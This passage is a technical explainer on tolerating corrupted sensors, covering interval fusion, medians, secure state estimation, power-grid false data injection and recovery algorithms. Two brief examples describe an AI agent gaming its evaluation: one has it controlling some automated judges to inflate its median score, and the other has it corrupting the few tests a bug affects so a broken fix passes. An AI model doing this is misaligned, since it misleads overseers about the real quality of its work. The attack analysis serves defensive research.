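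Corruption of a third or more of the sensors does less harm here than the same share of corrupted computers does to agreement among them. Ivanov, Pajic and Lee prove in *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* that as long as f is less than n/2, the combined interval is no wider than the two widest honest intervals added together. This is because each end of it lies in an honest interval, and all honest intervals contain the true value. If the honest sensors are equally precise, the combined interval is therefore at most twice as wide as one of theirs. A system that knows how wide each sensor's interval should be can also reject any that are too wide, and the combined interval is then never wider than the widest interval allowed.

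### Corrupted intervals that avoid detection

With exact readings, a reader who knows the true value also knows which sensors are wrong. Rushby shows by example that this can fail when readings are noisy. In a numerical version of the example, four sensors report [8, 12], [10, 16], [11, 14] and [14.1, 15], with f = 1. The result is [11, 12], and the last sensor is clearly corrupted. If the lower end of its interval drops slightly to 14, the point 14 lies in three intervals, and the result becomes [11, 14]. The first and last intervals still don't overlap, so one of those two sensors is corrupted, but the reader can't tell which.

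A shift of a tenth of a degree has widened the result by two degrees, and Rushby notes that such a jump could jolt the machinery the reading controls. He recommends Schmid and Schossmaier's variant, which runs from the (f + 1)th highest lower end to the (f + 1)th lowest upper end. This variant gives [11, 14] in both cases. It always contains Marzullo's interval, and small changes in the readings change it only slightly.

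Ivanov and colleagues study an opponent that tries to widen the result without its corrupted sensors being detected, so each false interval must overlap the result. In the worst case, corrupting the f least precise sensors makes the result no wider, because their wide intervals can stretch it just as far when they are honest. Corrupting the f most precise sensors achieves the greatest possible width, so the researchers advise protecting those first.

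The order of reporting also matters when sensors share a wire, as in a car, because a corrupted sensor that reports last can see all the other intervals before sending its own. In one simulation, five sensors had intervals of width 5, 5, 5, 5 and 20, and two were corrupted. The combined interval had an average width of 6.7 when the most precise sensors reported first and 10.3 when the least precise did.

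The region where the most intervals overlap can miss the true value. *Quantum-Enhanced Distributed Sensor Fusion* (2026) describes the Brooks-Iyengar algorithm, a later alternative to Marzullo's, as reporting that region. Suppose the temperature is 10, one honest sensor reports [8, 10], four others report [10, 12], and two corrupted ones report [11, 12]. Six intervals overlap between 11 and 12, but only five include 10. Marzullo's method gives [10, 12], which includes the true temperature. The 2026 paper keeps the limit of fewer than n/3 corrupted sensors.

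### Medians and trimmed means

Combining intervals requires a guaranteed limit on honest errors, and many instruments have none. If errors follow a bell curve, an interval of three standard deviations on each side misses the true value about 0.3% of the time, and each miss counts as one of the f faulty sensors the method can tolerate. The alternative is to combine single numbers instead of intervals.

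The median is the middle reading when the readings are sorted. A trimmed mean drops the f lowest and f highest readings and averages the rest. With 2f + 1 sensors, only the middle reading remains, so the trimmed mean equals the median.

Trimming may drop honest readings and keep false ones, but every reading it keeps is within the range of the honest ones. If a reading above every honest one survived, the f readings dropped from the top would be at least as high. That would make f + 1 corrupted readings, but at most f are corrupted. The same argument applies at the bottom.

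For example, seven thermometers in a 20-degree room would show 19.4, 19.6, 19.8, 20.0, 20.2, 20.4 and 20.6 if all were honest. An opponent who wants a high result corrupts the coldest ones and sets them to 35. The trimmed mean here drops two readings at each end:

| Corrupted | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 22.2 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| 2 | 24.4 | 20.4 | 20.4 |
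| 3 | 26.6 | 25.3 | 20.6 |
| 4 | 28.7 | 30.2 | 35.0 |

The breakdown point of an aggregator is the share of readings that an opponent must control to move the result arbitrarily far. One reading is enough to break the mean. This trimmed mean breaks down at three of seven, and the median at four. No aggregator can do better than one half, because an opponent with half of the readings can create the same tie as with the four thermometers and set the two groups arbitrarily far apart.

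The rows before breakdown show how much bias an opponent can cause even when the system tolerates it. Three corrupted thermometers move the median by 0.6 degrees, to the highest honest reading. Readings of 21 instead of 35 would have had the same effect without looking unusual.

Adding sensors doesn't remove the bias that corrupted sensors cause in the median if the corrupted share stays the same. Suppose that honest errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and that the opponent chooses its sensors without knowing their errors. In a very large group, the opponent can move the median by 0.14 degrees if it corrupts 10% of the sensors, and by 0.97 degrees if it corrupts 40%.

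Scores behave the same way. Suppose five automated judges score an agent's work. The three honest judges give it 6, 7 and 8, and the agent controls the other two. By setting both of those scores to 10, the agent raises the median from 7 to 8. It gains a point while controlling fewer than half of the judges, and it would gain more if the honest judges disagreed more.

### Averaging each sensor over time

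Repeated readings can reduce the spread among honest sensors, which leaves an attacker less room to bias the estimate. *Secure State Estimation with Byzantine Sensors* (Ren, Mo and colleagues, 2019) studies n sensors that repeatedly measure a fixed quantity. The attacker controls the same f sensors throughout and knows both the true value and the estimation method. The paper uses large-deviation analysis to find how quickly the probability of an error larger than a chosen size δ falls as readings accumulate.

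For identical sensors, they prove that a simple method achieves the fastest possible fall, whatever the value of δ. The reader averages each sensor's readings over time and takes the trimmed mean of the n averages. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, their results imply that after k rounds the probability of a larger error is roughly

exp(−k (n − 2f) δ² / 2σ²).

If every sensor were honest, n would replace n − 2f. Corrupting f sensors therefore has the same effect as removing 2f honest ones, because each corrupted sensor provides no information and forces the reader to trim a reading from the opposite end. Seven thermometers with two corrupted are as informative as three honest ones, and need about 7/3 as many rounds as seven honest ones to reach the same confidence.

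Ren and colleagues also prove that the reader loses nothing by keeping only the averages. The full record doesn't help expose the corrupted sensors, because a competent opponent can make their readings look like ordinary noise.

A more general method handles sensors that differ. It measures how badly each candidate value fits the averages after ignoring the f sensors that fit worst, collects the best-fitting candidates, and reports the centre of that set. In a simulation with four sensors, one of them corrupted, false shifts of 3 or more had no effect when δ was 1, and shifts of 8 or more had no effect when δ was 3. An opponent therefore does better with moderate false shifts.

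These guarantees require that errors vary independently from one reading to the next. Averaging doesn't remove a constant calibration error, so the spread among honest sensors stops shrinking once only such errors remain. The guarantees also fail if more than f sensors are corrupted, or if the opponent keeps switching which sensors it corrupts until it has contaminated most of the averages. Marzullo's method similarly lets sensors fail and recover, but no more than f different ones may fail while the reader collects its intervals.

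### Several readers

Computers acting on noisy readings may only need results that are close together. *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1986) requires the honest computers' final values to be within a chosen distance of each other and within the range of the honest starting values. When message delays have a known limit, its method needs at least 3f + 1 computers to tolerate f faulty ones, the same number as exact agreement.

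In each round, every computer sends its value to all the others, drops the f lowest and f highest values it received, and averages some of the rest. With four computers and f = 1, it averages the two that remain. Suppose the honest computers A, B and C hold 19.6, 20.0 and 20.4, and the corrupted one sends 35 to A, 0 to B and 20 to C. Their new values are 20.2, 19.8 and 20.0, so the spread falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Dolev and colleagues prove that the spread at least halves every round. It falls faster when a smaller share of the computers is corrupted. With ten computers and f = 1, it falls by a factor of eight per round.

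The method also works when there is no limit on delays, where no protocol can guarantee exact agreement, but it then needs more than 5f computers. Attiya, Flam and Welch (2025), in *Why Canonical Rounds Fail for Optimal Byzantine Resilience*, attribute this higher number to the use of canonical rounds, in which each computer sends a message to everybody, waits for n − f messages from that round, and moves on. They prove that when n is more than 3f but at most 5f, no algorithm built only from such rounds can reach agreement in a bounded average number of rounds, even if it makes random choices. Their argument also covers approximate agreement. Algorithms that work with 3f + 1 computers add an exchange that ensures the honest computers have a large set of messages in common before they calculate anything.

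## Recovering the state of a moving system from partly corrupted sensors

Each thermometer in the earlier examples measured the whole quantity of interest. In a car or a power grid, different sensors measure different parts of the system, and those parts change from moment to moment. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, cite earlier work showing that an attacker who falsifies the velocity measurements of a car's anti-lock brakes can make the driver lose control. How many corrupted sensors such a system can tolerate depends on what each sensor measures and on how the system moves.

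### The linear model

Control theorists describe a moving system by its state, the numbers that describe it at one moment and, together with its rule of motion, fix its future. For a cart on a straight track, the state is its position and velocity. The standard model has two equations:

x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

Here x(t) is the state at step t, and A is a matrix (a table of numbers) that turns the present state into the next one. The list y(t) holds the n readings, and each row of the matrix C gives one sensor's honest reading as a function of the state. The attack term e(t) has one entry per sensor, which is always zero for an honest sensor and can be anything for a corrupted one. The reader knows A, C and the readings, but not the state or which sensors are corrupted. The reader can subtract the effect of any known control inputs, so Fawzi and colleagues leave them out at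 this stage.

Suppose the cart rolls without friction, with position x1 in metres and velocity x2 in metres per step. At each step, the position becomes x1 + x2 and the velocity stays at x2. A position reading of 10 fits any velocity, but if the same sensor reads 13 one step later, the velocity must be 3. Two readings from one position sensor therefore determine the whole state. A velocity sensor gives no information about position, however long it runs, because the cart's position has no effect on its velocity.

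A system is observable if its uncorrupted readings over time determine its state. The cart is observable with one position sensor but not with velocity sensors alone. If the state consists of d numbers, d successive rounds of readings are enough, because under this model every later reading is a fixed combination of the earlier ones. Fawzi and colleagues point out that waiting longer therefore never raises the number of corrupted sensors a reader can tolerate. Recovering the state at one moment is also enough, since the reader can use A to calculate the rest.

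The rule of motion also restricts what the opponent can send undetected. If a position sensor shows 50, 20 and 90, the reader can tell from that sensor alone that it is corrupted, because no cart with a constant velocity produces those readings. But if the opponent sends 50, 53 and 56, the readings describe a possible motion, and the reader can detect the corruption only by comparing them with the other sensors.

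### The 2f condition

If two possible initial states differ by z, their uncorrupted readings differ at step t by CAᵗz, because the model is linear. This difference is what the sensors would read if the system started at z. A difference z shows on a sensor if that sensor's entry of CAᵗz is nonzero at some step t. For example, a shift in the cart's position shows on every position sensor and on no velocity sensor.

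Fawzi and colleagues prove that a reader can recover the state despite any f corrupted sensors exactly when every nonzero difference z shows on more than 2f sensors. In symbols, with supp(v) for the set of nonzero entries of v and T for the number of rounds of readings, the condition is

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹z)| > 2f for every z ≠ 0.

When f is 0, this says that every difference shows on at least one sensor, which is ordinary observability.

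To see that the condition is necessary, suppose that some difference z shows on only 2f sensors or fewer. Split those sensors into two groups, L and M, of at most f each, and compare two cases:

- The true state is z, and the opponent has corrupted M and made its sensors show zero.
- The true state is 0, and the opponent has corrupted L and made its sensors show what they would show for z.

In both cases, L shows the readings for z, while M and every other sensor show zeros, the others because z produces no signal there. By the two-worlds argument, no method can always be right. Adding the honest readings for some other state x to both cases makes x + z and x indistinguishable in the same way, so the problem isn't limited to states near zero.

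The condition is also sufficient. Suppose two different states both explain the readings, one with the sensors in L corrupted and the other with the sensors in M corrupted, where L and M each have at most f members. Any sensor outside both groups is uncorrupted under both explanations, so the two states must produce the same readings on it at every step. The difference between the states can then show only on sensors in L or M, of which there are at most 2f. This is impossible if every nonzero difference shows on more than 2f sensors, so only one state fits the readings.

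A difference can show on at most n sensors, so n must be greater than 2f, the same limit as for direct sensors. Chong, Wakaiki and Hespanha prove the same result for systems that move continuously instead of in steps in *Observability of linear systems under adversarial attacks*. They say they expected to need only n greater than f, so that at least one sensor is honest, and found it somewhat unexpected that n has to exceed 2f.

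### Removing sensors

Shoukry and Tabuada restate the condition using k-sparse observability, which means that a system is still observable after the removal of any k sensors. If the difference between two states shows on only 2f sensors, the system is not 2f-sparse observable, because the remaining sensors can't distinguish those states. Recovery despite f corrupted sensors is therefore possible exactly when the system is 2f-sparse observable. Chong and colleagues state the equivalent condition that every set of n − 2f sensors must be enough to observe the system.

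If a reader knows which sensors are corrupted, f-sparse observability is enough, because the n − f honest sensors determine the state. A reader who doesn't know must also rule out false explanations in which up to f honest sensors are treated as corrupted, and this requires 2f-sparse observability.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Sensor Attack and Resilient State Estimation*, use 2f-sparse observability to recover the state but need only f-sparse observability, which they call redundant observability, to detect an attack. To go unnoticed, an opponent has to make all n readings match honest readings from some other state, so it has to change every sensor that would read differently in the two states. If every two different states give different readings on more than f sensors, an opponent that controls at most f can't do this.

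### A cart with five sensors

Suppose the cart has three position sensors, P1 to P3, and two velocity sensors, V1 and V2. The cart starts at 10 metres and moves 3 metres per step. An opponent corrupts P2 and P3 by adding 40 metres to every reading.

| Sensor | Readings at steps 0, 1 and 2 | If the cart started at 10 | If the cart started at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 10, 13, 16 | Honest | Corrupted |
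| P2 | 50, 53, 56 | Corrupted | Honest |
| P3 | 50, 53, 56 | Corrupted | Honest |
| V1 | 3, 3, 3 | Honest | Honest |
| V2 | 3, 3, 3 | Honest | Honest |

If f is 2, both starting positions fit the readings. Choosing the explanation with the fewest corrupted sensors gives 50, which is wrong. The opponent succeeds by corrupting two of the five sensors, fewer than half, because a shift in position changes the readings of only three sensors and the condition requires more than four. The two velocity sensors are uncorrupted, but they would give the same readings wherever the cart was.

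With one corrupted sensor, the reader always recovers the state. If the opponent corrupts a position sensor, the reader uses the position on which the other two agree. If the opponent corrupts a velocity sensor, the reader can calculate the velocity from the position sensors.

Even with two corrupted sensors, the reader can be certain of the velocity. Two carts moving at different velocities can be at the same place at most once, so a difference in velocity shows on all five sensors. If two states each explain the readings with two corrupted sensors, they can differ on at most four sensors, so they must have the same velocity. When a system falls short of the condition, part of its state may therefore still be recoverable with certainty.

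Adding two position sensors raises the number of correctable corruptions to two, because a shift in position then changes the readings of five sensors. Adding two velocity sensors instead leaves the number at one, although the cart again has seven sensors. Five position sensors alone would also tolerate two corruptions. In this example, velocity sensors add nothing to the tolerance, so the total number of sensors does not determine it.

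For larger systems, checking the condition set by set takes a long time. With 20 sensors and f = 5, the engineer has to confirm that the system remains observable after removing each of the 184,756 possible sets of ten sensors. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (Mao, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) proves that the general problem is coNP-complete, so no method can solve every case quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

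They also give a quick test for a large class of systems. It uses eigenvectors, which are states that the rule of motion only rescales, by a factor called the eigenvalue. The test applies when each eigenvalue has only one eigenvector, apart from multiples of it. To tolerate f corrupted sensors, every eigenvector must then show on more than 2f sensors. The cart's only eigenvector is a shift in position with zero velocity, because a cart at rest stays where it is. It shows on the three position sensors, so the cart again tolerates one corrupted sensor.

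### Why most systems reach the limit and the cart doesn't

The cart tolerates fewer corrupted sensors than the limit of two out of five. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems reach the limit, meaning that if the entries of A and C are chosen at random from a continuous range, the probability of falling short is zero.

In a simplified version of their argument, the limit requires that the state can still be determined after any 2f sensors are removed. If f is the largest whole number below n/2, removing 2f of the n sensors leaves at least one, so it is enough if every single sensor can determine the state alone. Finding the state from d readings of one sensor means solving d equations in d unknowns, which works unless their determinant is zero. The determinant is a polynomial in the entries of A and C, and for some choices of them it isn't zero. The choices that make it zero therefore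 take up no volume in the space of all choices, just as a curve drawn on a page has no area.

The cart is an exception because some entries in its matrices are exactly zero. Position has no effect on velocity, and the velocity sensors don't measure position. Real systems contain many such zeros, because most parts of a machine don't act directly on most others and a sensor usually measures one thing. The result that holds for almost all systems is therefore weak evidence about any particular one.

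A tiny change to the system can satisfy the condition without helping much. Suppose a weak spring pulls the cart towards the start of the track, changing its velocity at each step by −0.001 times its position. Two successive velocity readings are then enough to calculate the position, so every sensor alone determines the state and the system tolerates two corrupted sensors. But at 10 metres, the spring changes the velocity by only 0.01 per step. If each velocity reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the calculated position has an error with a standard deviation of about 140 metres. Shoukry and Tabuada quantify sparse observability with the restricted eigenvalue. It is above zero whenever the system is 2f-sparse observable, and a value close to zero means that some difference between states barely affects the readings of the sensors that remain after 2f are removed.

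Fawzi and colleagues show that engineers can create a stronger link on purpose. Their plant has a local controller, wired directly to its own measurements, and a remote supervisor that receives readings over channels an attacker can reach. If the local controller can steer the whole state, it can change the plant's rule of motion so that the supervisor tolerates the largest possible number of corrupted channels. For the cart, the controller would act like a strong spring, pushing the cart towards a fixed point with a force that depends on its position. The tolerance would rise from one to two without any new sensors. However, the supervisor would depend on the local controller's measurements, which have to stay outside the attacker's reach.

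A controller also usually can't avoid the limit by steering the system without knowing its state. Fawzi and colleagues prove that if some control rule brings the system to rest faster than any part of its motion would die away by itself, whichever f sensors the opponent corrupts, then the state can be recovered despite f corruptions. If it couldn't, the opponent could make some nonzero state produce the same readings as the state 0. The controller would respond identically to both, and since it must leave a system at rest undisturbed, it would also leave the other system undisturbed. That system would then settle no faster than it does without control, which contradicts the assumption. The speed requirement is necessary because a system whose state halves at every step comes to rest with no sensors at all.

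### False data injection in power grids

Power grid operators estimate the grid's state from meter readings and a model of the grid. The estimators in this literature treat the grid as steady and use one round of readings at a time, so the model reduces to y = Cx + e, with no equation for how the state changes. The 2f condition then requires Cz to have more than 2f nonzero entries for every nonzero z.

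Estimators normally check for bad measurements. The program finds the state that best fits the readings and examines the residual, the part of the readings that this state doesn't explain. A broken meter usually leaves a large residual. Some checks also cover several bad readings that interact, and Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) observe in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that at first glance these checks seem able to stop a deliberate attacker as well.

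A small residual doesn't guarantee that the readings are honest, because coordinated false readings can agree with one another perfectly. If the attack term has the form Cz for some state z, the readings are Cx + Cz = C(x + z), exactly what an honest grid in the state x + z would produce. The estimate moves by z and the residual doesn't change, however large z is. Liu and colleagues show that an attacker who knows the grid's configuration can use such attacks to introduce arbitrary errors into certain state variables.

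In a simple example, one thermometer shows 20 degrees in one room, another shows 15 in a second room, and a gauge shows the difference, 5. An opponent who changes the first thermometer to 25 and the gauge to 10 produces three readings that agree. An opponent who controls only one sensor can't do this. If it changes only the first thermometer, the readings are 25, 15 and 5, and the reader knows that something is wrong. But changing any one of the three would make them agree, so the reader can't tell which to drop.

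The security index is the smallest number of sensors on which the readings for two different states can differ, and therefore the smallest number an opponent must corrupt to present a false state undetected. Chong and Kuijper (2016), in *Vulnerability of linear systems against sensor attacks*, introduced an index of this kind for moving systems, using ideas from the theory of error-correcting codes. It corresponds to the minimum Hamming distance between permitted sequences. Tabuada and Shoukry (2019), in the lecture slides *Secure state-estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, likewise say that in a k-sparse observable system the readings for any two states differ on at least k + 1 sensors. Someone reading the sensors can detect f corruptions if f is less than the index, and correct them if 2f is less than the index.

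| System | Sensors | Security index | Detects up to | Corrects up to | Largest f below half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five thermometers in one room | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Cart, 3 position and 2 velocity sensors | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Cart, 5 position and 2 velocity sensors | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Two rooms and a difference gauge | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Power network with 14 buses | 35 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

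The last row comes from a standard test network that Fawzi and colleagues use, in which buses are the points where lines, generators and loads connect. Of its 35 sensors, 34 measure power and one measures the rotor angle of a generator. Power flows depend on the differences between angles, so shifting every angle by the same amount changes only the angle sensor's reading. Fawzi and colleagues note that the state cannot be recovered if an attacker corrupts the angle sensor, and they keep it out of the attacker's reach in their tests. The network therefore tolerates no corrupted sensors unless the angle sensor is trusted, although a count of 35 sensors would allow a tolerance of up to 17.

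The same counting applies to software tests that score an agent's repair. Suppose a suite has 200 tests and the bug affects the results of three. An agent that corrupts those three can make a broken program look repaired, because the other 197, left unaltered, pass whether or not the bug is fixed. Adding 100 tests of unrelated features doesn't change the number the agent has to corrupt.

### What the guarantee assumes

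The reader must know the rule of motion. Suppose that friction takes away 2% of the cart's velocity at every step, but the reader's A leaves it out. Honest position sensors show 10, 13 and 15.94, and honest velocity sensors show 3, 2.94 and 2.88. No frictionless motion fits the readings of any single sensor, so the reader concludes that all five are corrupted when none is. Allowing for small mismatches avoids this error but lets an opponent hide small false shifts. If the reader estimates A from past readings, an opponent who corrupted those readings can distort the estimate, which also affects how the reader interprets the honest sensors. An opponent who can also push the cart adds an unknown input, and recovery then requires a stronger condition.

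The condition for recovering the state is the same even if, as Mao and colleagues assume, the attacker knows the state, the model and every measurement, and coordinates all the corrupted sensors.

The proof also covers nonlinear systems, because it uses only the fact that the honest readings for any two states differ on more than 2f sensors. Linearity makes this easier to check, because the engineer can look at each difference z instead of every pair of states. Kim and colleagues extend the results to a class of nonlinear systems. For recovery, they also require the system to stay observable after any 2f of its sensors are removed, and since observability in a nonlinear system can depend on the inputs, they require it for all inputs.

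Fawzi and colleagues assume that the set of corrupted sensors is fixed, which they consider realistic when taking over a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state. They add that if the set changed at every step but stayed the same size, the attacker would have to keep abandoning sensors it controlled. *Secure Mode Distinguishability for Switching Systems Subject to Sparse Attacks* (2017) cites work by Chang and colleagues that relaxes the assumption by letting the set change over time.

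As with Marzullo's intervals, the limit applies to the number of different sensors the opponent corrupts while the reader collects its readings. Suppose the cart has five position sensors and the opponent can corrupt only one at a time, but can switch at every step. A reader who uses two rounds of readings faces at most two corrupted sensors, which is within the limit, but over five rounds the opponent could corrupt all five.

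Noise causes the most trouble in practice, because the condition assumes that uncorrupted readings follow the model exactly, so that any mismatch proves corruption. Chong and colleagues show that if the noise is bounded, one of their methods also bounds the error in the recovered state. Kim and colleagues show the matching result for detection, that if their alarm does not go off, there is either no attack or one too small to distinguish from noise.

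Mishra and colleagues calculate how much corrupted sensors increase the error when the noise follows a bell curve. Even a reader who knows which f of the n sensors are corrupted can't guarantee a smaller average squared error than the least informative group of n − f sensors allows, because the opponent can corrupt the other f and make them show only zeros. Mishra and colleagues prove that their method does as well as this over a long enough period without being told which sensors are corrupted. Ren and colleagues find that f corrupted sensors do as much harm as losing 2f honest ones. The two results are compatible because Ren and colleagues study how quickly the chance of a large error shrinks, while Mishra and colleagues study the average squared error over a long period.

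Both results depend on many rounds of readings, and every extra round gives an opponent who can switch sensors time to corrupt another one.

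## Finding the state when nobody knows which sensors lie

The 2f condition establishes whether the readings determine a moving system's state. Whoever reads the sensors still has to calculate that state without knowing which ones are corrupted, and the obvious method can take too long to be useful.

### The smallest set that explains the readings

Fawzi and colleagues propose searching for the smallest set of sensors whose corruption would explain the readings. The method first checks whether one state accounts for the readings of all n sensors. If none does, it leaves out each sensor in turn, then each pair, and so on, until some state matches every reading of the remaining sensors.

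This search finds the true state whenever any method can. If the system satisfies the 2f condition and the opponent has corrupted at most f sensors, the true state explains the readings with at most f corrupted sensors. No other state can do the same, because the 2f condition rules out readings that fit two states within that limit. The search doesn't require knowing f. It can return the wrong state when the opponent corrupts more sensors than the system tolerates, as in the example where two false position sensors made 50 metres look like the simplest explanation.

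The difficulty is the number of sets to try. With seven sensors, of which at most three are corrupted, there are only 64. With 20 sensors and up to nine corrupted there are 431,910, and with 35 sensors and up to 17 corrupted there are about 17 billion.

Mao and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so, like checking the 2f condition, it has no method that is quick in every case unless P = NP. Their proof uses systems in which nothing moves. The unknowns are the shifts that the opponent may have added to each sensor's reading, and the readings give fewer equations than unknowns. The smallest corrupted set corresponds to the solution with the fewest nonzero shifts, and finding such a solution is a standard signal-processing problem that was already known to be NP-hard.

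### Adding up mismatches instead of counting sensors

Fawzi and colleagues replace the search with a calculation that a computer can do quickly. They adapted it from work by Candes and Tao on correcting errors in transmitted numbers. For any candidate state, the reader does the following:

1. It calculates what each sensor should have shown at every step.
2. For each sensor, it combines the mismatches over all steps into one magnitude, such as the square root of the sum of their squares.
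3. It adds up the magnitudes of all n sensors.

The reader then chooses the state with the smallest total. The total is a convex function of the state, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and a program that keeps moving downhill reaches it. Unlike the exact search, which counts the sensors that disagree with a state, this method adds up the sizes of their disagreements. For a single round of readings from five thermometers in one room, the chosen state is the median reading.

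The substitute can fail where the exact search succeeds. Suppose three sensors measure a temperature of 20 degrees, but the third reports it in tenths of a degree, so its correct reading would be 200. An opponent makes the third sensor show 350. The exact search returns 20, because 35 would require two corrupted sensors. The convex method minimizes the total mismatch, which is 150 at 20 degrees and 15 + 15 = 30 at 35 degrees, so it returns 35.

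Fawzi and colleagues give the exact condition for success. For a difference z between two states, let Gᵢ be the list of readings that z would produce on sensor i. The method corrects f corrupted sensors exactly when, for every nonzero z and every set K of f sensors,

Σ ‖Gᵢ‖ over the sensors in K < Σ ‖Gᵢ‖ over all the other sensors.

Any f sensors must together account for less than half of the total response to any difference between two states. If f sensors accounted for half or more of the response to a difference z, an opponent could make them show the readings for state z when the true state was 0. The total mismatch for z would then be no larger than the total for the true state. This condition implies the 2f condition, because if a difference shows on only 2f sensors, the f with the strongest responses carry at least half of the total.

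In the temperature example, dividing the third reading by ten solves the problem. Rescaling doesn't always work in a system with several state numbers, because a sensor can respond strongly to one difference and weakly to another. Fawzi and colleagues describe a system that needs no rescaling. Each of several numbers has its own sensor, and at every step the numbers move one place round a ring. After a full turn every sensor has measured every number once, so all the sensors respond equally to any difference. The convex method then works whenever fewer than half the sensors are corrupted.

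### How the convex method performed

Fawzi and colleagues tested the method on a random system with 25 state variables and 20 sensors. For each number of attacked sensors, they ran 200 trials, choosing the starting state, the attacked sensors and the false values at random each time. The false values were 20 times as large as the state. With fewer than six attacked sensors, the method recovered the exact state within 15 steps in every trial. It needed more steps on average as the number of attacked sensors rose.

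At most nine of 20 sensors can be corrupted if the state is to be recovered. The exact search could probably have tolerated nine in the same 13 steps, because it requires that every pair of sensors can determine the state, and two sensors supply 26 readings in that time for the 25 unknown numbers. The shortfall therefore seems to come from the convex substitute.

The second test used the power network with 14 buses and 35 sensors. Its state has ten numbers, the rotor angle and frequency of each of five generators. The trials exempted the angle sensor from attack, because the 34 power sensors can't detect an equal shift in all the angles. The method had no information that the angle sensor was exempt.

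It recovered the state in fewer than ten steps in every trial with up to four attacked sensors, although the graph's caption gives the range as fewer than four sensors. With up to 12 attacked sensors, it succeeded in more than 90% of trials.

These figures come from random attacks. There are about 548 million ways to choose 12 of the 34 sensors, and the trials tried 200. Tolerating 12 corrupted sensors means recovering the state whichever 12 they are, so a deliberate opponent needs only one set that prevents recovery. That opponent would look for the sensors with the largest share of the response to some difference in the state, and would make their false readings consistent with one another. The 90% success rate at 12 sensors therefore doesn't show that the grid tolerates 12, and the perfect scores at lower numbers don't prove tolerance at those numbers. The trials also had no measurement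 noise.

### Voting on one part of the state at a time

Mao and colleagues found a large class of systems whose state can be recovered without a search or a convex substitute for one. Their method splits the state into parts that change in different ways and takes a separate vote on each.

Suppose a cup of tea cools in a room at 15 degrees. The tea starts 8 degrees above the room, and this excess halves at every step, so a thermometer in the cup shows 23, 19 and 17. The system has two eigenvalues, 1 for the constant room temperature and ½ for the excess. One uncorrupted thermometer in the cup is enough to find both the room temperature and the excess. The drop from 23 to 19 is half of the excess, so the excess was 8 and the room is at 15. A thermometer on the wall shows only the room temperature.

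A sensor observes an eigenvalue if its readings alone determine the part of the state that changes at that rate. If 2f + 1 sensors observe an eigenvalue, the reader can compute that part from each sensor separately and take the majority value, which is correct when at most f sensors are corrupted. With three thermometers in the cup and two on the wall, five sensors observe the room temperature and three observe the excess. The reader can therefore recover the room temperature when up to two sensors are corrupted, but the excess only when at most one is. If an opponent makes two cup thermometers both show 35, then 25, then 20, the reader still gets the correct room temperature of 15 but computes an excess of 20 instead of 8.

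If at least 2f + 1 sensors observe every eigenvalue, the reader can recover the whole state in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size. Splitting the state takes work proportional to the number of sensors times the cube of the number of state variables. Checking how many sensors observe each eigenvalue is also quick, whereas checking sparse observability directly is coNP-complete. This is because one can prove that a system is not sparse observable by naming the sensors to remove, but there seems to be no comparably short proof that a system is sparse observable.

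Voting can fail in systems that the exact search can solve. Mao and colleagues give an example with two numbers that change at the same rate and six sensors, three reading the first number and three reading the second. The system tolerates one corrupted sensor, but no sensor observes the eigenvalue, because each reads only one of the two numbers that belong to it. A vote within each group of three solves this case, but there would be no such groups if every sensor read a different mixture of the two numbers.

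When each eigenvalue has only one eigenvector, up to scaling, the vote succeeds whenever any method can. In the model of a steady power grid, by contrast, the state never changes, so every state variable belongs to the eigenvalue 1 and changes over time cannot help separate them. The proof of NP-hardness also uses systems of this kind.

Parts of the same system can differ in how hard they are to recover. In one of Mao and colleagues' examples, with four sensors and one of them corrupted, voting recovers one part, another requires a search, and the third can't be recovered because only two sensors respond to it. Searching only the parts that need it reduces the work, but the researchers conjecture that no fast method exists for those parts.

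A random system like the one in the first simulation almost always has distinct eigenvalues, so in exact arithmetic the vote would tolerate all nine corrupted sensors. But 25 numbers would have to be calculated from 25 readings of each sensor, and a small error in the readings could become a large error in the result, as it did for the cart on a weak spring.

### Filters and satisfiability solvers

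Where voting isn't possible, the reader can run many estimators side by side. Mishra and colleagues do this with Kalman filters, which predict the next state from the rule of motion and then correct the prediction with each new reading, giving less weight to noisier sensors. The reader runs one filter for every group of n − f sensors and looks for a group whose readings agree with its filter's estimate. In a test with a state of 20 numbers and five sensors, two of them attacked, there were ten groups of three, and only the group of three unattacked sensors passed.

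The number of filters in such a bank grows as fast as the exhaustive search. The power network, with 35 sensors, would need 52,360 filters to tolerate four corrupted sensors and about 417 million to tolerate 11.

Mishra and colleagues shorten the search with a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for combinations of true and false values that meet a list of constraints. The method repeats four steps:

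1. The solver picks a set of at most f sensors to treat as corrupted.
2. A second program tests whether the remaining sensors are consistent with one another.
3. If they aren't, it removes sensors one by one to find a smaller group that is still inconsistent.
4. It adds the constraint that at least one sensor in this smaller group is corrupted, and the solver picks again.

The third step saves the most work. With 15 sensors and five corrupted, there are 3,003 ways to choose the ten honest ones. A failed test on its own eliminates only the group it examined, but if the second program finds three sensors that can't all be honest, the new constraint eliminates all 792 groups that contain those three.

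Mishra and colleagues compared the two searches on systems with 50 state variables and three to 15 sensors, a third of them attacked, and averaged the times over 50 runs. At 15 sensors, the solver was about ten times faster than trying the groups in turn, and its advantage grew with the number of sensors. They report this as a graph and a ratio, and give no times in seconds in the text. The comparison covers only the search, because they ran the filters for every group before either search began. They give no limit on how long the solver could take in the worst case.

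### Attacks small enough to pass as noise

An opponent can hide small false readings in the mismatch that the reader has to allow for noise.

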